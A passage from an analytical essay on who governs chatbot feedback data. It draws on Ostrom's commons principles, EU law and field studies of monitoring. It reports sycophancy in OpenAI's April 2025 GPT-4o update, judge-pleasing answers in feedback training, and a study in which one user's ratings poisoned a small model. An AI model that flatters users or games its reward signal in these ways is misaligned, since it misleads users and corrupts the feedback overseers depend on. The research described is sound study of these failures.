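In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model learned what people buy from their purchases and how to answer their objections from their replies. Few of the 8,249 replies were open criticism. About two-thirds stated a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. Leaving these out of training harmed the model's handling of complaints the most.

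The tests used old logs rather than live customers, and a language model judged whether a complaint was resolved. One of the paper's examples suggests why that matters. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model said the outfit had to arrive that day, recommended sets from two of the same brands and mentioned 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the complaint as resolved, though the example doesn't show that the clothes could arrive on time.

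### Too few careful ratings

Suppose a careful rating takes a user 1 unit of effort and improves the model by 10 units in total, spread evenly over 1,000 users. That user gets back 10/1,000 = 0.01 and is 0.99 worse off, so a self-interested user won't bother. But if all 1,000 users contribute a rating, each receives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for an effort of 1 and ends up 9 ahead. This is under-provision, in which people contribute too little, unlike the overuse in Hardin's pasture.

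The example fits ratings better than corrections. Meta's users seldom leave hearts, but more than a quarter of the messages in WildChat contain feedback. Someone who tells a chatbot that it has misread the question can get a better answer straight away, so the correction is worth making even if nobody else benefits. People have much less reason to judge an answer they have finished with, for instance by checking whether medical advice was right or returning a week later to report that a recipe failed.

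The ten-thousandth rating of the same sort of answer probably adds very little, which the arithmetic also leaves out. A provider therefore needs ratings from a good range of people more than it needs one from everybody. It can also pay for ratings, as Meta does for its helpfulness scores, just as a village can hire labourers to clear its irrigation canal. Unlike the labourers, though, hired annotators are at a disadvantage because they don't know what the user wanted. Cai and Li consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions, and suggest rewarding attentive ones with credits or badges. Penalties for poor ratings could make the shortage worse, since anyone worried about a penalty can stop rating.

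### Careless and uninformed ratings

Bad ratings are a form of pollution, usually without any ill will. Cai and Li's method for detecting careless users, which shows people answers from a stronger and a weaker model, rests on a simple formula:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a half-attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. But a fully attentive user would also pick it 60% of the time if μ were 0.6, as would a very inattentive one (η = 0.2) if μ were 1. The provider therefore has to estimate μ separately, for example by having experts label a few dozen pairs.

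Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining choices. In four comparisons, this raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by one to six points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and made no difference. Careless simulated users clicked at random, which is convenient for the test, but real people in a hurry may lean towards the longer answer or the first one they see.

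The conditions in which people rate answers can bias many raters in the same direction. These shared errors are harder to catch, and checking whether raters agree won't remove them, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

Even sincere reactions can mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes 127 runs, lasting from two weeks to a year, in which very small language models carried out 30 shopping or customer-service tasks a day and were trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite resignation as success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training.

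In the customer-service tasks, the customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Filtering out insincere customers would not have helped, because these customers meant their thanks. Whoever designs the training is at fault for using customers' reactions as evidence of something the customers can't see.

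Kongsilp also tried a stricter judge that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. The lessons remained clean, but there were few of them, and by day 60 the models had fallen back to the level of models that judged their own work. These results come from simulated users and models far smaller than commercial chatbots, so we can infer little from them about how quickly ChatGPT would decline, but any provider that filters feedback faces the same trade-off between the quality of the feedback and the amount left to train on.

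### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

Honest, attentive users can also reward the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

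OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

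Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' approval and later described this as "the wrong call". Thumbs ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test, so a fault that pleased people in training was likely to please them in the test too.

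This was a provider's error of judgment. Users had no duty to anticipate what their clicks would do to the model, and removing careless raters would not have solved the problem. OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting the feedback correctly. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results were good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Those remedies are internal, and the episode also supports the case for outside checks on providers.

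### How much do people prefer agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preference for models that agree with them, the obvious explanation for the GPT‑4o episode, is weaker than it sounds. The Meta researchers examined three collections of human choices between answers: votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, and Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid.

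In the Arena votes, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable in the remaining cases. The gap between the first two figures was 8.6 points, compared with 10.6 for the crowdworkers and only 1.5 for Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

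Invalid claims about morality or relationships were an exception. For these, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment, where raters leaned towards the less agreeable answer. This may be partly because Arena voters choose what they personally like, whereas Community Alignment asks people to judge with a range of values in mind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training. They did not train a model on these choices, and none of the three collections consists of a provider's own thumbs ratings, so the study can't establish what went wrong with GPT‑4o.

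A weak preference can still have a large effect once training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out mathematically. In the idealised case, preference tuning changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · r(x, y))

The score r comes from the reward model, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model endorses it in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer endorsement to correction by only 55 to 45. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that endorses the belief then scores 0.2 higher than one that corrects it.

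| Training pressure (β) | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. If the model had initially endorsed the belief in only 1% of answers, the figure at the highest pressure would be about 7%, so a model that rarely endorses false beliefs to begin with is much safer. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises when answers that agree with false beliefs are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones, and they found this bias to be common in their experiments. They propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing the model's sycophancy.

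Of these failures, optimizing too hard for a useful signal is the closest to overuse. But it is better described as an error of judgment, like the GPT‑4o release, because the provider alone sets β.

Another difficulty is that people usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might be distorting users' beliefs, making their value judgments for them or taking over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up than average.

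Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up from earlier in such a conversation would still count as approval. The study is observational, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may want to defer to the model. Unlike the Meta study, though, it concerns ratings a provider collected from its own users.

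Better human ratings would not remove sycophancy altogether, because it can also come from an AI judge's scoring guides or from information about the user in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write scoring guides for them. Some of the guides told the judge to reward answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. They also found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, without further training.

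### Deliberate manipulation

Some contributors may set out to corrupt a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that one user's ratings could change what a small open model told everyone. They used models with about 7 billion parameters and a standard dataset in place of ordinary users' feedback, and they could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. The effects were mostly weaker when the model answered freely than when it chose between set options.

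Strategic rating also pollutes the data, but it needs a different remedy from careless rating. A filter for random clicking may miss someone who rates carefully but strategically, and rewards for attentive rating could end up going to that person. Penalties make more sense for strategic raters than for people who are merely hurried or polite, provided that the provider can tell them apart.

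## Who holds which rights over feedback data

The provider currently makes most decisions about feedback, including whether to ignore or penalise a dishonest rater. But ownership is a bundle of separate rights, and others already hold some of the rights over feedback data.

### Five rights in a fishery

Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), divided property in a shared resource into five rights.

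1. Access is the right to enter the resource, such as a fishing ground. For feedback data, it means being able to look at the records.
2. Withdrawal is the right to take something out, such as fish. A provider exercises it by training a model on feedback. (The term has nothing to do with a user withdrawing consent.)
3. Management is the right to decide how people may use the resource, and to improve it. Fishers exercise it when they reserve an area for one kind of net, and a provider when it chooses a filter or the weight of a reward signal.
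4. Exclusion is the right to decide who has access and how they may pass it on.
5. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management or exclusion.

People with only the first two rights act within rules that others have made. Alaska's salmon fishers could catch fish and even sell their permits, but the state legislature and a commission set the terms. On Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, the net fishers also had management rights. They agreed that no crew could set its net directly in front of or behind another's, though they couldn't keep newcomers out. Members of a Turkish lagoon cooperative could also keep newcomers out, and in 1983 they caught three outside boats while patrolling their boundary. They could not sell their control of the lagoon, but lobster fishers in Mexico's Ascension Bay could sell their individual patches to one another.

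Schlager and Ostrom found that people in the Turkish fishers' position often had enough reason to invest in a resource for the long term, even without the right to sell. This finding weakens the case for making a right to sell one's data the main remedy for users. A user could sell copies of all their chats and still have no influence over what a model learns from them.

### Defaults and opt-outs

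Providers usually have the right to train on conversations in consumer accounts by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default in ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as also using conversations by default, although Anthropic describes training on Claude chats as something users choose to allow. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, users had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Anthropic alone decided to change the rule, but users could accept or refuse training. Those who accepted also let Anthropic keep their new conversations for five years instead of 30 days.

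Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on a business's data unless it agrees, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes an organisation's data as "entirely owned by you". Companies that build on OpenAI's models can choose to share data from a single project or from the whole organisation. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the owner of a team's account can switch off the rating buttons for every member. An employer can therefore decide about feedback for all its staff, while consumers who wanted to act collectively would each have to change their own settings.

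Opting out mainly applies to the future. As of July and August 2026, the consumer terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) differed in what an opt-out does not affect.

| Provider | What opting out stops | What continues or remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on new conversations | OpenAI makes no promise about earlier conversations |
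| Anthropic | Training on new chats, and future training runs on stored ones | Models already trained, training runs already under way, and the use of safety-flagged chats to train internal safety models |
| Google | Training on future chats | Storage for 72 hours, human review for safety, and the use of chats to create anonymised data for improving services |

Deleting a Gemini chat doesn't remove it if a human reviewer has already seen it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

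All three companies also make an exception for ratings. If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. The company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them. Privacy-conscious users must therefore give up some privacy to rate an answer, which probably makes their views rarer in the data.

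*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that people should always be able to opt out. Opting out protects the person who does it but gives them no say over the shared model, which will still learn from everyone else.

### Who holds what today

Sorted by right, and taking EU data protection authorities as the regulator, the position in late 2026 is roughly as follows.

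| Right | Contributor | Provider | Business customer | Regulator | Non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Own conversations | All the records it keeps | Its own organisation's records | Can demand records in an investigation | In the EU, can request data about themselves |
| Withdrawal | Can copy own conversations | Trains on whatever the settings allow | Can use its own records | None | None |
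| Management | None | Chooses signals, filters and weights | Can switch off its members' ratings | Can restrict unlawful uses | None |
| Exclusion | Can keep own new chats out of training, with exceptions | Decides who else sees the records | Keeps its data out of training unless it agrees | Can ban unlawful processing | In the EU, can object to the use of data about them |
| Alienation | None over the pooled data | Can transfer control, within the law and its own promises | Can license its own records | None | None |

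The contributor's entries all concern their own conversations. Contributors can't affect how the provider treats the pooled data. The management row covers provider decisions such as counting hearts as 0.1 instead of 0.3. Providers can also limit their own rights. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* promises not to sell users' information to third parties, but this doesn't give users any control over the data.

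### What the rating buttons allow

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined how far ChatGPT's feedback features, such as the thumbs-down button, give users a say in how the model should behave. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 users about their feedback, then analysed what the interface made easy or hard.

Three-quarters of the respondents had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance or report a fault, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. Only 11% of them had heard back from OpenAI. The interface offered no way to discuss an answer with other users, submit a joint complaint or revise a rating. People who didn't use ChatGPT could not give feedback through the interface.

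Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited respondents through AI forums, their own social media accounts and a paid survey site, and they don't present the sample as representative. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35. The survey also can't show that the buttons made people focus on performance, since people who use a product every week may care most about whether it works anyway. The finding about collective feedback is firmer because anyone can check it by looking at the design.

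When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a competition for written reports of possible harms. By May 2024, it had added complaint categories to the thumbs-down button and sometimes asked users to pick between two answers. These changes make feedback easier to process but don't let users talk to one another. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI promised to let some volunteers try updates early. In August 2026, its help page still described feedback as something an individual attaches to a conversation.

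Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to talk with the public about what language models are for, and they doubt that better feedback buttons would be enough. Several companies have run group discussions about model behaviour, but separately from the buttons.

### Contributors supply, the provider takes

The members of the Turkish lagoon cooperative caught the fish, guarded the lagoon and set the rules. If their rules allowed too much fishing, their own catches would suffer, and they had the authority to change those rules.

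In deployment feedback, different parties hold these roles. A user who corrects ChatGPT is the provider, and OpenAI is the appropriator when it trains on the correction. OpenAI also makes the rules for both, though users may bear much of the harm from a bad rule. This is the main difference between feedback data and the cases Ostrom drew her principles from.

Contributors benefit by using the model that their feedback improves. Some fisheries also separate the roles, as Alaska's did. But the fishers there still took the fish themselves, and those who lived in the state could vote for the legislature that made the rules. ChatGPT's users don't draw on the pooled data or elect anyone at OpenAI.

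Because of this split, Ostrom's principles can't be applied to feedback data word for word. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), part of work associated with Mozilla and the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, adapts them for data. It starts from a wording of the collective-choice principle that gives most of those who take from the resource a part in decisions. For feedback data, those are the providers, who already have all the power. The framework extends the principle to everyone affected by the rules. This suits feedback much better, but it leaves the harder question of who belongs to the community.

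### Who would belong to the community?

Ruhaak and colleagues suggest using a commons' purpose to set its boundaries. A group first decides what the data is for and whom it should serve, then uses this to determine who may contribute, use the data or make decisions. A commons for improving medical answers could reasonably include patients and doctors, but it is much less obvious who should belong to one for improving ChatGPT in general.

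The narrowest option would be to give rights only to the people who leave feedback. They do the work, and the provider can identify them by their accounts. But they are not typical users. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings than occasional ones, and the most common reason for not giving feedback was not knowing it was possible. Rights that depended on contributions would favour people who already have the most influence on the model.

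Including all users would correct some of that but would still leave out many people the model affects. Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to comment on essays and gives a thumbs-up to the answers that save the most time. The provider learns from these ratings, but the pupils who have to work with the comments may never open the chatbot. A job applicant is in a similar position when an employer uses a model to summarise applications.

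Some people appear in other users' conversations, such as a colleague whose emails somebody pastes in. They mostly want to keep information about themselves out of training, and may not care how the model writes. A pupil has the opposite concern, because the feedback may contain nothing personal about the pupil but still change the comments the pupil receives. It would make sense to give the colleague a right of exclusion over the personal information and the pupil a share in management.

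If everyone affected by a popular chatbot belongs to its community, though, that community has no clear boundary and does not meet Ostrom's first principle. Cooper and Zafiroglu favour working through groups and institutions that represent the people most affected, in fields such as education and healthcare. A teachers' union and a parents' association could negotiate over feedback on schoolwork without anyone having to list every pupil. These bodies may not speak for the people they claim to represent, however, and the provider should not choose them.

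### Four other holders

Proposals to end the provider's sole control of feedback data usually involve a trust, a cooperative, an open pool or a public body, each of which would transfer different rights.

| Holder | Who could look at and use the data | Who would make the rules | Who could sell control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Anyone the trustees approve | Trustees, with a duty to the beneficiaries | Trustees, if the trust's terms allow it |
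| Cooperative | Anyone the members or their board approve | Members, usually with one vote each | Members, under the cooperative's rules |
| Openly licensed pool | Anyone | The publisher before release, then each user for their own copy | In effect nobody, because everyone has the data |
| Public body | Anyone the law or the agency approves | The agency, under the legislature | The state |

A data trust gives management and exclusion rights to trustees, who must act in the interests of the people the data came from. UK Biobank is a long-running example of a similar arrangement, although it is legally a charitable company and not a trust. It holds health and genetic data from about half a million volunteers and decides which researchers may use it. Volunteers can leave, but they don't vote on individual studies. The beneficiaries of a trust for chatbot feedback would want different things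 from the same model, and the trustees' duty of loyalty wouldn't resolve that conflict.

In a cooperative, members hold these rights themselves. People with an account at MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, can store health data there and decide which research projects may use it. They can also join the cooperative and help run it. But a hospital that supplied the records still has its own copy. Similarly, a cooperative that collected its members' exported ChatGPT conversations could license them to a smaller developer, but OpenAI would still have the originals and could train on them unless the members had opted out.

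An open pool gives everyone rights of access and withdrawal. WildChat offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and Jin and colleagues later trained on them. The publishers chose what to remove before release. Each developer then decides what to filter and what to reward, so contributors have no more control over training than they have at OpenAI. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded if a contributor changes their mind.

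The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a public voting site similar to Arena. The ministry publishes questions and votes from the site, which gives developers more evidence about what French speakers want. A public body can fund this work without needing to sell the data, and citizens can hold a government to account in a way they can't with a company. But the state then stores conversations people may not want it to see, and its priorities determine which languages and questions get attention.

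All four are better at creating a second supply of feedback than at governing a provider's own logs, which none of them can control unless the provider agrees or a law requires it. Running a second supply also costs money, and Ruhaak and colleagues note that a data commons needs rules for its funds and its contributors' time as well as for the data. The most direct way to move the management right would be to leave the records with the provider and give an outside body a binding say over filters and weights.

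### What European law lets people demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights over personal data about them, whether or not they are customers. They can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Google names "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for improving models with Gemini chats, which means that it doesn't need users' consent but must weigh its own interests against theirs. People can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

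A right to data portability lets people move data they have provided to one service to another. It applies where a company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, and Google relies on a contract when it uses chats to answer users' requests. A contributor could therefore take those chats to a cooperative. The right probably wouldn't cover scores a reward model had assigned to the chats.

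Individual rights can also serve a group. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Non-profit organisations can bring GDPR complaints for people who authorise them, and approved consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people. They can seek to stop unlawful processing, and sometimes to obtain compensation. But if the processing is lawful, neither route gives them a say in which ratings a provider rewards.

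The AI Act mostly puts duties on companies. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template that covers whether user interactions were included. The public can learn from this that a company trained on conversations, but not how much weight it gave to a thumbs-up. People can also complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026. The amendment postponed some of the Act's deadlines and banned tools that create sexualised images of people, a ban that BEUC welcomed in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*. Neither change gives contributors a say over training.

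A separate amendment would change the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. The Council's text would state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. It would also make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse, which might hinder organised requests like those of the Uber drivers.

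*AI* (2026), from the campaign group noyb, calls the plan "digital expropriation". It objects that companies could use decades of personal data without asking, including data about people who were never their customers. By contrast, *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the explicit legal basis as a gain.

The change may be smaller than either side suggests. EU data protection authorities consider it unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest to train models, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion. Cornelißen notes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that weighing would restrain companies. noyb expects it to favour them almost automatically. It also argues that the safeguards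 the Council added, including the right to object, already apply. That seems largely right, since people can already object wherever a company relies on legitimate interest.

### Can people pool private conversations?

Unlike fish in a lagoon, a conversation with a chatbot may contain private information, such as details of an illness or a failing marriage. This is a serious objection to any commons that works by pooling records. A majority of a fishery's members can set a catch limit for everyone, but a majority of a feedback commons' members should not be able to publish one member's medical questions. Even the member's consent may not be enough, because someone who asks for help with a message to their sister about a quarrel may reveal things she hasn't agreed to share.

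Removing names gives limited protection, because the details of a story can still identify the person in it. Under the Council's proposed GDPR text, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. It would count as personal again if that recipient passed it to someone who could, and the people running an open pool can't know in advance who will receive its data. The proposal would also require a company that found health details in its training data to delete them or, if this was technically impossible, to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

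The objection also applies to the present arrangement, because providers already pool these conversations when they train on them. Still, a single company's servers are safer than a public download. One way to reduce the risk is to share less, for instance only the lesson that people who ask for one word usually want one word. Such lessons are fairly safe to publish, but a person or a model has to read the conversations to find them.

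A community can make decisions about feedback data together without sharing the records. The conversations would stay with the provider, each person would keep the right to withhold theirs, and the community would decide what the provider may learn from the rest. This would not reduce anyone's privacy further, since the provider already has the conversations. However, the community would have to rely on the provider's account of what it did with the data unless someone independent could check it.

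## Monitoring: who checks how feedback is given and used

People who opt out of training have to trust that the provider's systems exclude their data. Those who stay in can't find out what the model learned from them. Fishers and farmers who share a resource also need to know whether others follow the rules, and Ostrom's fourth principle concerns who checks.

### Two jobs for a monitor

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes monitors as users, or people who answer to them, who "actively audit biophysical conditions and user behavior". On an irrigation canal, this means measuring how much water is left and watching for anyone who opens a gate out of turn. A farmer who only measures the water knows when it is running low, but not whether the cause is drought or a neighbour.

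Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) split the monitoring principle in two when they coded 77 field cases for *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource well, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. But this doesn't show that monitoring causes success, since neighbours who trust one another may be both more willing to patrol a forest and better at looking after it.

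Monitoring deployment feedback means checking both the people who contribute it and the provider that uses it. Providers already check contributors, for instance with filters like Cai and Li's, but no one accountable to the contributors checks the provider.

### Experiments in six countries

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated randomised trials in 747 communities that tested whether monitoring itself helps. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 communities chosen at random and compared them with the other 347.

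| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with the programme | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
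| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Purohit, in a brief with the same title, describes what the programmes had in common. Local partners, usually charities, trained residents as monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. The programmes then shared the findings with the rest of the community through leaflets, posters or meetings. The researchers measured the results using physical evidence, such as well pumps' electricity use, pollutants in the water and satellite images of tree loss, and surveyed residents at the end.

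In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring did some every quarter. Across all six, monitoring reduced use of the resource and made people better informed about it and more satisfied with it. Slough and colleagues call these effects modest. According to Purohit, they were largest where overuse was most severe.

Under monitoring, communities on average used less of the resource but showed no more stewardship of it. The researchers measured stewardship by asking about norms against damaging the resource and willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, a difference the researchers attribute to the institutions each place already had.

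Costa Rica's results were typical. EfD, a network of environmental economists, reports that after a year pumping had fallen and water quality and satisfaction had improved, all modestly. WUR, the Dutch university where one of the researchers works, says the estimates were imprecise, but the programme saved groundwater at least as cost-effectively as one promoting water-efficient devices in the same region. All the Costa Rican communities had expressed interest in taking part, so the effect might be smaller in communities that had not.

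### Low uptake in Brazil

Few of the 80 Brazilian communities took up monitoring, and activity fell further over the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) looked for reasons afterwards and found that uptake was less likely where leaders or residents had trouble coordinating, where the wells were physically hard to monitor, where people had other sources of water, and where the supply varied little. Purohit adds that the local partners had a weaker presence than elsewhere and that the water-level sensors didn't work in every community.

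Washington State University's *Researchers tap into how we might better manage water* (2021) attributes the lack of measurable effects in Brazil partly to low uptake. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of monitoring when people carry it out, but it does give good reason to think that outsiders can't count on people to monitor.

Chatbot users seem more like the Brazilian villagers than the Costa Rican ones. They are scattered, they can switch to other chatbots, and what they would monitor is hard to see. A scheme that relied on users volunteering to check a provider would probably fade quickly, and even the successful programmes paid their monitors.

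### Better governance without less logging in Liberia

In Liberia, by contrast, the monitoring happened but the forest still shrank. For *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*, Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021) worked with a local organisation that trained about four monitors in each of 60 communities. This cost roughly $1,200 per community for the year. The monitors patrolled the forest about three times and presented their findings at public meetings. More than three-quarters of people surveyed in these communities had attended such a meeting, compared with 11% elsewhere.

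Households became better informed about the forest and had more influence over the rules. Chiefs, who make deals with logging crews and can keep the proceeds, reported closer scrutiny. Households reported receiving more of the benefits. Satellite images showed about 7% less forest loss than in the comparison communities, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Inspections on the ground also found no drop in forest use.

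Christensen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that neighbours were competing little over the forest. Only about a quarter of households in the comparison communities had used it for private economic activity in the previous three months, and only 4% had seen a conflict over it between households in the past year. The second is that monitoring brought the chief's decisions closer to what people wanted, which included cutting trees. Although 95% thought it important to protect nature even at the cost of jobs, about 30% wanted more small-scale logging, farming and commercial leases in their own forest. The researchers concluded that conservation would probably require paying people not to cut trees. *Improving conservation payments* (Christensen, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Liberian programme that tests payments with better targeting and more accountability,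 because local elites may otherwise capture the money.

The Liberian result matters for feedback because monitors who answer to users will tend to defend what users want. If users enjoy flattery, better-informed users won't necessarily demand less of it. But they may get a fairer share of the benefits.

### Displaced logging in Uganda

Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, studied 110 Ugandan villages that already at least partly met most of Ostrom's principles, including clear boundaries and graduated sanctions. Three-quarters of the villages had weekly forest patrols, but outsiders did most of the patrolling, and nearly half of the villagers surveyed found it hard to judge even how large the forest was. In the experiment, six residents of each programme village were paid to inspect set paths every month, put up a poster and lead a discussion.

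Overall forest use did not fall. Along the monitored paths, 0.2% of the forest disappeared, compared with 0.4% in the other villages. The difference, about 450 square metres per village, was borderline statistically significant. In areas with less monitoring or none, the programme villages and their neighbours lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more per village. Two villages whose neighbours cleared unusually large areas account for much of that figure, but there was still an estimated net loss when they were excluded.

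Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively suggest that villagers moved their cutting elsewhere because they feared being caught. Neither the rules nor people's views on breaking them had changed much. The researchers recommend monitoring more of the forest, or making it hard to predict which parts nobody checks. If an audit covered only thumbs ratings, a provider could likewise give more weight to implicit signals, such as whether users rephrase a question.

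### A laboratory test of voluntary disclosure

Monitoring produces information, and it may matter whether people choose to share it. Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, tested this with 104 students in France. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a game in which each player took between 0 and 10 tokens from a shared pool. A player who took y tokens when the group took Y in total earned

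3y − 0.01875Y²

If all four players take 5 tokens, each earns 7.5 units. If one takes 10 instead, that player earns about 18.3 and the others about 3.3. If everyone takes 10, all earn nothing. Yet each player earns more by taking 10, whatever the others do, as in Hardin's pasture.

In one version, the computer showed the group how much each player extracted, without names. In another, players chose whether to show their own amount. In the last, they could also enter a false amount.

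| Rule | Average tokens taken |
|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | 9.22 |
| Voluntary disclosure, true figures only | 8.35 |
| Voluntary disclosure, false figures allowed | 8.66 |

Both voluntary rules led to significantly lower extraction than the compulsory one, and the difference between the two voluntary rules was small enough to be due to chance. If everyone took exactly the average, the drop from 9.22 to 8.35 would raise each player's earnings from about 2.2 to 4.1 units a round. Extraction rose towards the maximum under all three rules as the game went on.

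Dubois and colleagues attribute this to players copying what they see. Compulsory disclosure reveals even the greediest choices, whereas under the voluntary rule, players who took less were more likely to disclose it. When players could report false figures, those who lied took the most and typically reported about 5, the amount that would have been best for the group.

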